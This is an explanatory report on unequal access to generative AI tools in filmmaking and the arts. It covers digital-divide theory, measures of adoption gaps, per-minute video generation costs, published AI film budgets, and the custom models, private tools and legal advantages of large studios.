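# Unequal access to advanced AI tools in the arts and across countries, and whether the gap closes over time

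## What does unequal access to AI tools mean, and how is the gap measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video, sound or code from a request, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language. Film studios, game developers, museums, illustrators and musicians use it to sketch ideas and make finished material. The best tools cost money, and using them well also takes computing power, a fast connection, skilled staff and, for anyone who sells the result, some legal protection. A large studio has more of these resources than a freelance animator, and a rich country has more than a poor one. Unequal access to AI tools means the resulting differences within the arts and between countries.

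Researchers have long studied unequal access to computers and the Internet under the name "digital divide". Jan van Dijk, in the 2017 encyclopedia entry *Digital Divide*, dates the term to the United States in the mid-1990s and thinks it has caused much confusion. He argues that it suggests two separate groups with a fixed gap between them, when most of the inequality is relative and keeps changing. Access to AI is also a matter of degree. An illustrator on a free plan can use generative AI, but she may have fewer requests and a weaker model than a studio on a paid plan.

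### Models and the ways to reach them

Every generative tool runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets those numbers by training the model on huge collections of text, images or recordings. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. It also costs money, even when the user pays nothing, because each request takes time on expensive chips. Video takes far more of that time than text.

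A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model loses the label as better ones arrive. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. An open-weight model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion (released in 2022), has trained parameters that anyone may download and run, subject to its licence. A model can in principle be both frontier and open-weight, because "frontier" describes how good it is and "open-weight" describes how its developer distributes it.

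Users can access AI tools in four main ways. Free tiers usually limit the number of requests, the quality of the output or the choice of model. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for higher limits. Customers can also have their own software call the model directly through an API (application programming interface), for which the developer charges per unit of output, such as dollars per minute of video. Finally, users can run a model on their own hardware, but only if it is an open-weight model. They need a computer with a strong enough graphics chip and someone to install and maintain the software, but they pay no fee per image.

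Whether people pay once or repeatedly may affect access as much as the amount they pay. DiMaggio and Cohen's *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* compares the early spread of television and the Internet in the United States. They argue that a recurring charge holds people back more than a high one-off price, and point out that radio and video recorders spread quickly while telephone service and cable television spread slowly. These are only a few cases, and the need to run wires to every house may also have slowed telephone and cable. But AI subscriptions and API fees are recurring charges, so the argument may also apply to AI.

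### Having a tool, using it well and gaining from it

The first-level divide is inequality in access to a technology. For example, a documentary maker lacks access if an AI video service does not accept her payment card, however skilled she is.

Eszter Hargittai argued in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001) that counting who was online would become less useful as more people joined. Her project invited randomly sampled Internet users to a university campus and recorded their screens as they looked for various kinds of information online. The early results, from about sixty people in one New Jersey county, showed large differences in how long the searches took. A sample that small is enough to show that skill varies a lot among people who have access, but not how much it varies in the whole population. The second-level divide is this inequality in skill, together with inequality in how people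 use the technology. For example, two directors may pay for the same video generator, but only one may be able to keep a character's face consistent over forty shots.

The third-level divide is inequality in how much people benefit from using a technology. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, use the term for the tangible outcomes of being online, and other scholars trace it to a 2011 paper. For example, two composers might use a music generator equally well, but one has a publisher who turns the extra output into paid commissions, while the other's clients now expect the same work for less money.

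In *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, Van Dijk and Hacker (2003) separate four barriers to access: no interest in the technology or fear of it, no equipment or connection, too little skill, and too few opportunities to use it for anything significant. They complain that public debate focuses on equipment. In *A Framework for Digital Divide Research*, Van Dijk adds that people pass these barriers in order and that the process starts again with every innovation. People with slow Internet connections, for example, had to start again when broadband arrived. If that is right, generative AI will restart the process repeatedly, since a new model can make last year's skills and subscription out of date.

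The different levels of access seem to have different causes, which is the best reason to distinguish them. In a 1998 official Dutch survey that van Dijk and Hacker analyse, household income was the most important factor in who owned computers and related equipment. Income mattered much less, or not at all, for skills and use, where age and gender were surprisingly important. A subsidy that put a computer in every home would therefore have closed the gap in ownership but left the gaps in skills and use largely unchanged.

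A second-level divide can also run in an unexpected direction. Studies of the early Internet found that better-educated people spent more of their time online on email, news and finding information, while less-educated people spent more on social media and entertainment. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted 2024 conversations with a free Microsoft chatbot by purpose and found something close to the reverse between countries. Schoolwork made up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. Their sample contains only people who had come back to the chatbot several times, and in poor countries such people may well be students, so the result describes early users rather than whole populations.

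Each level needs its own kind of measurement. A survey can ask whether people have a tool, but in *The Evolution of the Digital Divide*, van Dijk warns that such questions often confuse having a connection with using it, and some people with a connection never use it. Skill is harder to measure. Most surveys ask people to rate themselves, and men rate themselves higher than women do, but van Dijk reports that performance tests up to that time found large differences by education and none between the sexes. For benefits, he describes a Dutch survey that asked people whether the Internet had got them a job, a lower price, a new friend or a better hospital. Young and highly educated people reported more of these gains. These answers cannot show what the same people would have managed offline, and any survey that asks artists whether AI has helped them has the same weakness.

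### Point gaps, ratio gaps and time lags

Most published figures concern the first level, and even there the size of a gap depends on the arithmetic. An adoption rate is the share of a population that used a technology in a stated period. Dolničar, Prevodnik and Vehovar (2014), in *Measuring the Dynamics of Information Societies*, take two countries with rates of 40% and 10%. The point gap, one rate minus the other, is 30 percentage points. The ratio gap, one rate divided by the other, is 4. A time lag is also possible: if the leading country stood at 10% seven years ago, the other is seven years behind. (Economic historians use a related measure, the adoption lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and keep it apart from the intensity of use afterwards.)

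These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a gap is closing. Dolničar (2008), in *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics*, gives an invented case in which group A goes from 10% in 2003 to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2006, while group B goes from 5% to 10% to 15%. The gap in percentage points stays at 5, but the ratio of A's figure to B's falls from 2 to about 1.3. The time lag doubles, since B reaches 10% one year after A and 15% two years after A.

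Her remedy is to report all three measures and then look at the process that generates them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population or between countries, usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the remaining non-users run out. The logistic function is a common way to write it:

share of users in year *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

*K* is the ceiling, the share of a group that will ever adopt; *r* is the growth rate; and *m* is the midpoint, the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. The table compares two groups that both grow at a rate of 1 a year, with midpoints at year 4 and year 6. It shows what happens if the later group eventually catches up completely, and if its ceiling is only half its population.

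| Year | Earlier group | Later group, full ceiling | Point gap | Ratio gap | Later group, half ceiling | Point gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10 | 6.6 | 0.9% | 11 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 | 2.7 | 13.4% | 60 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44.0% | 54 | 2.2 |

With a full ceiling, the point gap rises from 10 to 46 and falls back to 10 as the two groups move along the curve, although the later group stays two years behind throughout. With a half ceiling, the gap starts at 11 points, climbs to 60, and settles permanently at 50. The two cases show nearly the same point gap in year 2, and in both the gap has widened sharply by year 5.

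Early data cannot show whether a gap is a delay or permanent, even when the ratio gaps in year 2 differ as much as 6.6 and 13.3. Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost exponential, so halving the ceiling has the same effect as a further delay of about 0.7 of a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the growth rate). A group with a full ceiling and a midpoint of 6.7 would stay within half a point of the half-ceiling group through year 4 and within about two points in year 5, differences that an ordinary survey could easily miss. By year 8 it would be at 79%, against 44% for the half-ceiling group.

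The size of a ratio gap also depends on whether it compares the people who use the technology or the people who don't. In year 8 of the full-ceiling case, the earlier group is only 1.1 times as likely to use the technology, but the later group is 6.6 times as likely to be without it.

So comparing the gap in a new technology with the gap in an old one means little unless both are at a similar stage of adoption. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, therefore compares each European country's generative AI gap with its Internet gap in the year when overall Internet use was at a similar level. He measures both gaps in percentage points and as a ratio, and he planned to call the result dependent on the measure if the two led to opposite conclusions. The method excludes many countries, mostly those where the Internet was already too widespread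 when the survey series began.

### Normalization or stratification

The two columns of the example correspond to two rival expectations that the political scientist Pippa Norris set out in 2001. In *Understanding the Digital Divide*, a chapter of her book from that year, Norris likened studies of the Internet's effects to "blurred snapshots of a moving bullet". The first expectation, normalization, is that groups start at different times but end at the same level, so the gap is temporary. The second, stratification, is that the group that started ahead stays ahead.

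One reasonable argument for normalization is that early buyers pay high prices, which finance the improvements that make a product cheap for everyone else. Radio, television and the telephone did reach almost every household in rich countries. On this view, which Dolničar attributes to the writer Benjamin Compaine, the market will remove the divide on its own, and treating it as a social problem makes little sense.

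Defenders of stratification reply that a lower price for the basic product does not mean equality, because computers age faster than televisions and need a stream of new software and paid services. More importantly, van Dijk and Hacker accept that gaps in possession will more or less close, if only because the leading groups reach their ceiling, but predict that gaps in skill and usage will grow. The two camps can therefore agree about the first level, possession. The prediction about usage was partly a conjecture when van Dijk and Hacker made it. They admitted that they lacked data over time and that evidence for a similar, older theory about who learns most from the mass media had been inconclusive. By 2017 van Dijk could report that less-educated people in some rich countries spent more time online than highly educated people, but that the highly educated still used the Internet more for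 work, career and study.

Dolničar distinguishes people who cannot afford a technology, or do not know what it could do for them, from people who reject it for their own reasons. This distinction matters more in the arts than in most fields because some painters, writers and actors refuse generative AI on principle. Lower use among them in a survey is therefore not necessarily evidence of exclusion.

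The hardest problem may be deciding which technology an adoption curve should track. Van Dijk and Hacker object that S-curves suit a radio or television, which stays recognisably the same, much better than a computer, which is a very different machine ten years later. Generative AI changes even faster than computers. The share of artists who have used any generative AI tool could approach 100% while the share with a current frontier video model stays small, and both would be correct measures of how many artists have AI.

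## What does it cost to make finished work with the best generative tools?

Because video needs so much computing, a short film is a demanding test of what the best tools cost. A simple formula gives the bill:

total cost = *F* × *R* × *P* + *W*

*F* is the number of finished minutes, *R* is the number of minutes generated for each minute kept, and *P* is the API price of one generated minute. *W* is the cost of everything else: staff time, a computer, editing software, music, voices and the sound mix. Price lists give only *P*, and makers of AI films tend to leave much of *W* out of their published budgets.

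### Prices per generated minute

*AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compares models that turn a still image into video with sound. Evaluators see two clips made from the same image by unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The firm converts the votes into an Elo score, which is higher the more often people prefer a model, and lists the developer's API price. On 26 October 2026, the votes could not reliably separate the top seven models, but their prices ranged from $2.55 to $34.12 per minute of video. Google's closed model Veo 3.1 cost $24.00 per minute and ranked thirteenth. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer MiniMax H3, an open-weight model that cost $4.80 per minute, to Veo 3.1 about two times in three.

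Some of the price difference comes from resolution. The cheapest two of the seven, FLUX 3 Max and MiniMax H3, had 720 and 768 lines. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 cost $9.07 at 720 lines in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August, and $22.45 in October, when the list no longer had the 720-line label. (Prices also change within months, so resolution may not explain all of that.)

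Two models that score equally on single clips can still differ in ways that matter to a filmmaker. In *캐릭터는 시댄스 2.5, 대사는 클링, 음향효과는 일레븐랩스로!*, a feature in the Korean magazine *Cine21*, 이 (2026) asked the "AI directors" of seven short films how they worked. They ran the generative tools alongside established directors. Lee Ban-seok used Seedance 2.5 partly because the production's terms required it, but he also found that hands disappeared in fast action scenes with other models. Bae Jae-hyung chose Kling because it followed instructions and copied movement from filmed footage well.

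A filmmaker who generates 20 minutes of video for each minute she keeps needs 200 generated minutes to make a ten-minute film. At the August price of Seedance 2.0, which then led the ranking, they would have cost about $1,800. The table uses the October prices and adds Pika H3 Flex from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a list for video made from text prompts, as it stood on 25 November. It compares each total with monthly incomes of $4,000, $800 and $80, which are round figures chosen to illustrate a rich, a middle-income and a low-income country, not official averages.

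| Model | Price per minute | 200 minutes | Months of income at $4,000 | At $800 | At $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika H3 Flex (open-weight) | $2.10 | $420 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| FLUX 3 Max | $2.55 | $510 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| MiniMax H3 (open-weight) | $4.80 | $960 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | $9.12 | $1,824 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 23 |
| Wan 3.0 | $12.00 | $2,400 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Seedance 2.0 | $22.45 | $4,490 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 56 |
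| Veo 3.1 | $24.00 | $4,800 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 60 |
| Seedance 2.5 | $34.12 | $6,824 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 85 |

With MiniMax H3, generation would cost about a week's income at the highest of the three levels and a full year's at the lowest. Some models are much cheaper. Agnes-Video-V2.0 cost $0.30 a minute in August, so the 200 minutes would cost $60, but evaluators would have preferred the leading model's clip about five times in six.

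According to RCTV's *AI video stack 2026*, Google offers Gemini Omni Flash free inside YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create, which suits short clips better than a ten-minute film. A subscription's price per minute is its monthly fee divided by the minutes of video it provides at the resolution the film needs. A hypothetical $30 plan would have to provide more than 6.25 minutes a month to beat an API price of $4.80 a minute. At 6.25 minutes a month, one subscriber would need 32 months to generate 200 minutes, so the cap on a cheap plan can matter more than its fee.

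### How many attempts a film takes

The 20 in the example is an assumption, and professional films may need far more. *Hell Grind* is a 95-minute fantasy film from Higgsfield AI, a startup that sells a video generation platform. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports, with some scepticism, that 15 people in Kazakhstan made it in 14 days. The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind* reports that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generated clips to produce 253 shots, or about 64 per shot.

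*R* was probably higher than 64. Bleasdale, in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind*, mentions a written prompt of 3,000 words for each 15 seconds of video. If every clip ran 15 seconds, the team generated about 4,000 minutes, or 160 for each finished minute. The ratio of clips to shots is lower because the average finished shot lasted about six seconds.

With *R* at 160, the ten-minute film would cost $7,680 to generate with MiniMax H3 and about $54,600 with Seedance 2.5. Lowering *R* back to 20 cuts the cost by a factor of eight, slightly more than switching from Seedance 2.5 to MiniMax H3 does. Skill therefore saves money, although a high *R* may also reflect difficult scenes or high standards.

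Higgsfield says the whole film cost under $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. That is about $4,200 of computing per finished minute, which roughly fits the list prices. If the rest of the film took as many attempts as the first part, each generated minute cost about $26, a little more than the October price of Seedance 2.0, one of the models the team used. It is less clear whether anyone paid the $400,000. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests that the budget reflects what the generations cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's own platform.

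Kim Kwang-jip, who runs the Korean AI studio Meta-K, gave a similar estimate at a festival in Taipei. According to Фильм Про's *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы*, he said generating a 100-minute film can cost as much as 500 million won ($366,000), or $3,660 a minute. He compared each new render to exposed film stock. The studio pays for one render if a client sends ten corrections together, but for ten if the client sends one a day. Careful planning therefore saves money, as it did when directors shot on 35-millimetre film.

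Other producers spend very little. *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026) cites a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin that large companies in Hangzhou make 100-minute dramas for under 20,000 yuan ($2,981). That is less than $30 per finished minute, which would buy about six minutes of generated footage at MiniMax H3's price and leave nothing for staff. These companies must use most of what the model generates, use cheaper models, or pay less than the list price, as large buyers sometimes can.

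### Renting and owning

RCTV recommends LTX-2.3 for artists who would rather run an open-weight model at home than pay by the minute. It runs on consumer graphics cards with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. MiniMax H3 is also open-weight, but some open-weight models are far too big for a home computer.

Buying a card becomes cheaper than renting after *C* / (*P* − *E*) generated minutes, where *C* is the price of the card and *E* is the cost of electricity per generated minute. Suppose the card costs $2,000 and electricity costs 10 cents a minute. LTX-2.3 Pro costs $4.80 a minute through its developer's API, so the card would pay for itself after about 430 minutes. But few people would rent LTX-2.3 Pro at that price, because Pika H3 Flex costs $2.10 a minute and, going by the November scores, evaluators would prefer it four times in five. Compared with renting Pika H3 Flex, the card would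 pay for itself after 1,000 minutes, and its owner would still have the weaker model. Those 1,000 generated minutes would yield 50 finished minutes if *R* is 20, or about six if *R* is 160.

Owning a card therefore suits people who retry often or already have a suitable one for games. It also replaces a recurring charge with a single payment, which would be an advantage under DiMaggio and Cohen's argument about television and telephones. But for someone earning $80 a month, $2,000 is 25 months of income, and they must pay it all before making anything. A single card is also slower than a service that can run many requests at once.

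Owners also face the risk that video models age quickly. The Korean film *Raphael* took sixteen months to make, and Lee Sang-wook of the broadcaster MBC's AI lab said in Taipei that the scenes his team generated at the start looked dated by the end, Фильм Про reports. A studio that rents can switch to a newer model mid-production, but an owner can switch only if the new model is open-weight and fits on the card.

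### Labour

Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone. Dean (2026), in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film*, reports that it took 242 hours (about six 40-hour weeks), or about four and a half minutes per generation. If each clip lasted ten seconds, the 3,229 clips would cost about $2,600 at MiniMax H3's price. Mendiboure's time would be worth about $6,000 at $25 an hour. Another solo filmmaker, van gogh pretzel 1998, reports in *Next Floor* making almost 1,000 images and videos in about 120 hours over three weeks, or more than seven minutes each.

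Generation makes up a larger share of the cost where wages are lower, because Artificial Analysis lists a single price in dollars for each model. At 160 hours of work a month, the three incomes in the table come to $25, $5 and 50 cents an hour. If the ten-minute film takes 242 hours of work, as *Catacombs* did, and $960 of generation, then generation is 14% of the combined cost at the highest income, 44% at the middle one and 89% at the lowest. Low wages have long made poorer countries cheap places to make films and animation, and that advantage may shrink as more of the budget goes to a service that costs the same everywhere.

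Generating clips is only part of the work. For *The Old Man and the Piano*, one of the seven Korean shorts, the model could not match the hands to the music, so the AI director, Hwang Se-jun, hired two pianists. Chen (2026) reports in *AI opens new creative possibilities for filmmakers* that the pianists practised for a week before Hwang filmed them from several angles and gave the footage to Seedance 2.5. The film also had a composer and a surround-sound mix. Other teams built sets in the 3D program Blender to keep the background the same from shot to shot. Hong Jin-uk, who worked on another of the shorts, told *Cine21* that he often spent a whole day on one shot.

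These problems are greater in feature films. *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* (Baek, 2026) reports that the makers of the 138-minute *Raphael* spent 14 months editing to keep the characters' appearance and movements consistent. Ten artists sometimes spent a day on a single shot. One person can finish a feature much faster by accepting lower quality. The Asia Business Daily's *A Film Entirely Created by AI to Hit the Big Screen* describes a feature that its director made in just over two months with help only from voice actors, and says it falls short of ordinary commercial films.

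### Published budgets

Many of the most striking budgets come from companies that sell the tools. Patton (2026) explains in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free* that Higgsfield uses its films to teach its methods and attract users, and does not claim to be a film studio. Artlist, which licenses music and stock footage and now sells AI video tools, made a Super Bowl commercial in three days for $5,000. Ynetnews' *Israeli company Artlist powers Hollywood’s first AI-hybrid film* says the company wanted to show that almost anyone can make films with AI.

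Such budgets can hardly include normal wages. Artlist says in *How AI turned a $3K budget into a cinematic animated film* that three people made the two-minute *First Flight* in 30 days for under $3,000. Even if the generation had been free, each of them would have earned less than $1,000 for the month. Artlist compares this with a Pixar short, which it says takes more than 40 specialists and $2 million to $5 million, but that budget presumably covers salaries.

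The reported cost of Artlist's science-fiction series *The Arc*, about $38,000, has the same problem. It comes from gen-ai.news' *Can AI Make a Sci-Fi Series for $38,000?* (2026), which summarises a report by the trade publication IndieWire. Artlist's *The Arc Premiere in London* (2026) gives no budget, but it describes three and a half months of work by a director, an executive producer, a production company and a post-production company. They worked all night and seven days a week near the end, and lost three days when the voice tools produced inconsistent accents. Over that period, $38,000 is about $11,000 a month for everyone involved and all the AI generation. Neither account says whether Artlist charged the production for using its own platform.

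The table sets out published costs per finished minute. They differ by a factor of almost 200, partly because they count different things.

| Production | Length | Published cost | Per finished minute | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou dramas | 100 min | under $2,981 | under $30 | Caixin |
| *First Flight* | 2 min | under $3,000 | under $1,500 | Artlist, which sells the tools |
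| *Bersama Majulah*, a Singapore short | 4 min | $6,315 | $1,580 | its producer |
| Kim's estimate for a feature | 100 min | up to $366,000, generation only | up to $3,660 | head of an AI studio |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 min | under $500,000 | under $5,300 | Higgsfield, which sells the tools |
| *The House*, with real actors | 60 min | $343,000 | $5,700 | CJ ENM, its production company |

Claims about savings are even harder to check, because they compare a film with one that nobody made. Park Sin-woo, who directed the Korean short *Girl with a Blade: Happy Day*, told Chen that a live-action version could have cost 5 billion to 10 billion won (5 billion is about $3.8 million). Chen gives no budget for the AI version, which took four months and used technology from several AI companies. Park also said that AI let him try scenes he might once have thought impractical. Without AI, an artist like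 him would probably have made a more modest film, so the tools made his film more ambitious rather than saving him billions of won. Artlist goes further and promises that a $500,000 budget can put $50 million of "production value" on screen, but that figure is a judgement about how the film looks, not a saving.

Advertising offers a better comparison, because clients pay for similar work year after year. Kim said his studio made a Pizza Hut advertisement in two weeks for $22,000, while a similar one a year earlier had taken eight months and cost $1.4 million. He sells this service, so he has a reason to exaggerate, but the saving would still be large even if he exaggerated a good deal.

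For feature films the saving may be much smaller. *The House*, which combines actors filmed in an indoor studio with AI backgrounds and effects, cost 500 million won, which CJ ENM says is about a fifth of the usual cost (The Korea Times, 2026). Sports Kyunghyang's *Production costs are one-fifth* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a scene with a monster now costs almost the same as a scene of someone drinking coffee in a café. But a director who needs only everyday scenes can still work cheaply without AI. According to Resonate's *Korean Filmmakers Including ‘Train To Busan’ Director Turn to AI* (2025), Yeon Sang-ho made *The Ugly* for around 200 million won, less than half the cost of *The House*, and more than a million people went to see it.

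## What can large film, animation and game studios do with AI that independents cannot?

Anyone with a working payment card can use many of the best video models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to its editing app CapCut in spring 2026, when the model ranked in the top two on two public leaderboards. Paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East got access. Runway, which sells AI video tools, also offers other developers' models on its ordinary paid plans. Its *Product Updates & Changelog* lists new image models from Kling, Ideogram and MiniMax over four days in November 2026.

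Small game studios can also make objects and scenery with AI. Runway customers on the Pro plan and above can generate 3D models from text or pictures, and the Chinese company Tencent has openly released an updated version of its 3D generator, Hunyuan 3D. Someone still has to make the objects and scenery work inside the game, and a large studio is more likely to have a programmer free to do that.

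Large studios differ from independents more in their custom models, private tools, legal resources and distribution than in the terms they get from AI vendors. Large customers get somewhat better terms. Runway, for example, was offering up to two free months to businesses that signed by the end of 2026.

### Adapting a model to a studio's library

In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, agreed to let Runway fine-tune a video model on the studio's films, for Lionsgate's use only. *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation* reports that Lionsgate wanted the model for storyboards, editing and special effects, and that one of its executives expected to save "millions and millions of dollars".

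Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers cut the films into short clips and attach a written description to each. In a typical video generator, the training program then mixes random noise into a clip, and the model predicts the original from the noisy version and the description. The program measures the error, changes the model's weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The model keeps most of what it learned before, but its output moves closer to the look of the new clips.

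Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation, they replace a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables, and train only *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An independent with a strong enough graphics card can do this to an open-weight model if the licence allows it. But she lacks a large library that she may legally train on, and a developer willing to fine-tune a closed model for her.

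A year after Lionsgate announced its plan, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a single custom model built on the studio's catalogue was not enough for the large projects it had in mind. One of them said that even Disney's catalogue is too small "to create a model". A month earlier, Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had boasted that AI could turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime film in three hours.

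Lionsgate's library has more than 20,000 films and television titles, or 30,000 hours of footage if they average an hour and a half. An AI expert told TheWrap that a model needs as much data as possible to get muscles, physics and lighting right in all the shots a production might want. Google's Veo 3 still rendered lip movements poorly at the time, even though TheWrap says its training data included the whole YouTube archive. Fine-tuning on 30,000 hours is unlikely to fix faults that remained after training on far more. Lionsgate's library also has no single style for a model to learn, since it includes both *Twilight* and *John Wick*.

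I am wary of relying on the remark about Disney because it comes from an unnamed person and may refer to training a model from scratch, which takes much more data than fine-tuning.

 

A catalogue too small to train a general film-making model may still be large enough to train a narrower one, such as a model that draws a particular castle correctly. A few dozen pictures can be enough to teach an image model one character's face, because the model can already render faces and light. Jonathan Yunger, whose company Arcana Labs sells access to many models, told TheWrap that custom models of particular sets were among the most effective uses of the technology. Adobe (2026) reports that Disney's theme-park designers already use one custom model that turns hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art and another that makes images in the style of a given franchise.

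Lionsgate and Runway renewed their partnership in June 2026. According to Runway (2026), Lionsgate has taken a stake in the company and the two will develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes based on Lionsgate's existing titles. The announcement describes filmmakers using Runway's tools for storyboards and finished shots, but does not mention a custom model trained on Lionsgate's library. Chitwood (2026), in *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*, adds that the companies did not name the franchises the series will use. The jointly developed series was still a plan 21 months after the first deal.

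### Agreements with developers

Disney's agreement with OpenAI ended even less well. In December 2025, Disney announced that OpenAI's video generator Sora would make fan videos with Disney characters and that Disney+ would stream a selection of them. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* describes a three-year exclusive agreement covering more than 200 characters and clips of 30 seconds, with terms not yet final. The plan was mostly meant to entertain fans and would have done little for the artists who make Disney's films.

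On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and wind down its partnership with Disney. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, and that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licensing fee. Sora reportedly cost about $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 daily users by then, or more than $2 per user per day. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, thinks the two companies may also have been unlikely to ever agree on final terms.

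Independent filmmakers also lost Sora, but a subscriber could switch to another service the same day. Disney said in March, in a statement printed in Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End* (2026), that it would keep working with AI companies, but it did not announce its alliance with Adobe until November.

The Adobe alliance is closer to what a production team needs. Adobe gives Disney early access to new tools, assigns engineers and researchers to its productions, and customises models on its characters and settings. The first projects at Disney's film studios will be custom models for post-production and visual effects, according to a blog post by Adobe (2026). In return, Adobe can use Disney's parks, cruise line and sports network in its marketing. Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio’s IP* reports that Lionsgate got its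 stake in Runway without investing cash. A famous studio can apparently offer a developer publicity and characters in place of some of the money an independent would have to pay.

### Private tools

Netflix went further in March 2026 and bought InterPositive, a 16-person developer that the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. Davies (2026), in *'We do not want this. Humans are artists'*, gives the price as $587 million.

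InterPositive's model edits existing footage rather than generating films from written prompts. The Next Web (2026) explains that the company filmed its own training data on a controlled soundstage to teach the model how filmmakers compose, light and edit shots. The company then adapts the model to a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day of shooting, so that an editor can relight a scene, replace a background or adjust the colour. This largely avoids Lionsgate's problem, since the dailies were shot with the same actors, sets and lenses as the shots that need fixing.

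Independents cannot buy InterPositive's tool. Kulkarni reports in *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive* that Netflix plans to offer it to its creative partners but not to sell it. A small production company might therefore get access by making something for Netflix, and lose it when the contract ends. Partial substitutes include LTX Alphagen and Seedance 2.0. LTX Alphagen, which is included in Runway's ordinary plans, separates a subject from its background and can deliver the result in a professional video format. Seedance 2.0 can change a chosen part of an existing shot. Without a public comparison, it is hard to tell how much better InterPositive's results are.

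Netflix can justify the price of InterPositive because it makes enough titles to spread the cost, which a company that makes one film a year could not do. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, reports that Netflix may spend up to $20 billion on content this year, so the purchase price equals about 11 days of that budget. By mid-July, productions had used generative AI in 300 Netflix titles in 2026, mostly in post-production. Spread over 300 titles, the price would be about $2 million per title, and it would fall with every further title. This is only an illustration, since Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, described the results from InterPositive as "early days".

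### Rights, indemnities and labour agreements

A filmmaker who sells AI-generated work risks a lawsuit if it resembles someone else's. An indemnity is a developer's promise to cover a customer's legal costs in such a case. Developers usually limit indemnities to certain plans and exclude some uses, but a large studio has lawyers who can negotiate those limits. Adobe calls the output of its custom Disney models "commercially safe" but does not say in its announcement who would pay if a court disagreed. A small studio on a consumer plan may have no indemnity, and a distributor may refuse its film for that reason.

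A studio that owns a film may still need other people's permission to train AI on it. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that each production has many interested rights holders and that studio lawyers tend to seek permission first. Keanu Reeves, for example, might object to a model trained on his face even though Lionsgate owns *John Wick*. AI was also a major issue in the 2023 Hollywood strikes, and the contract that ended the actors' strike required a performer's consent for a digital replica. These rules slow large studios down, but small productions that hire union actors must follow them too, without a legal department.

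Studios' copyright claims can limit the tools that independents use. After a clip made with Seedance 2.0 showed the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, six Hollywood studios demanded that ByteDance stop training on copyrighted material and block users from generating clips based on it. ByteDance's CapCut now rejects uploaded images that contain copyrighted characters or real faces, so a filmmaker may be unable to use a photograph of her own lead actor, even with the actor's consent. It was unclear whether the filter also applied to people who used the model through other companies' APIs.

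Studios can also protect their work more easily. Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor, told TheWrap that a film made by "just putting in a prompt" would have a "Swiss cheese copyright", meaning that parts of it would be unprotected. A studio that adapts its own franchise would still own the existing characters. An independent filmmaker can get some of the same protection by writing the script and drawing the characters herself, but if she generates everything, competitors may be free to copy much of it.

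### What small teams made in 2026

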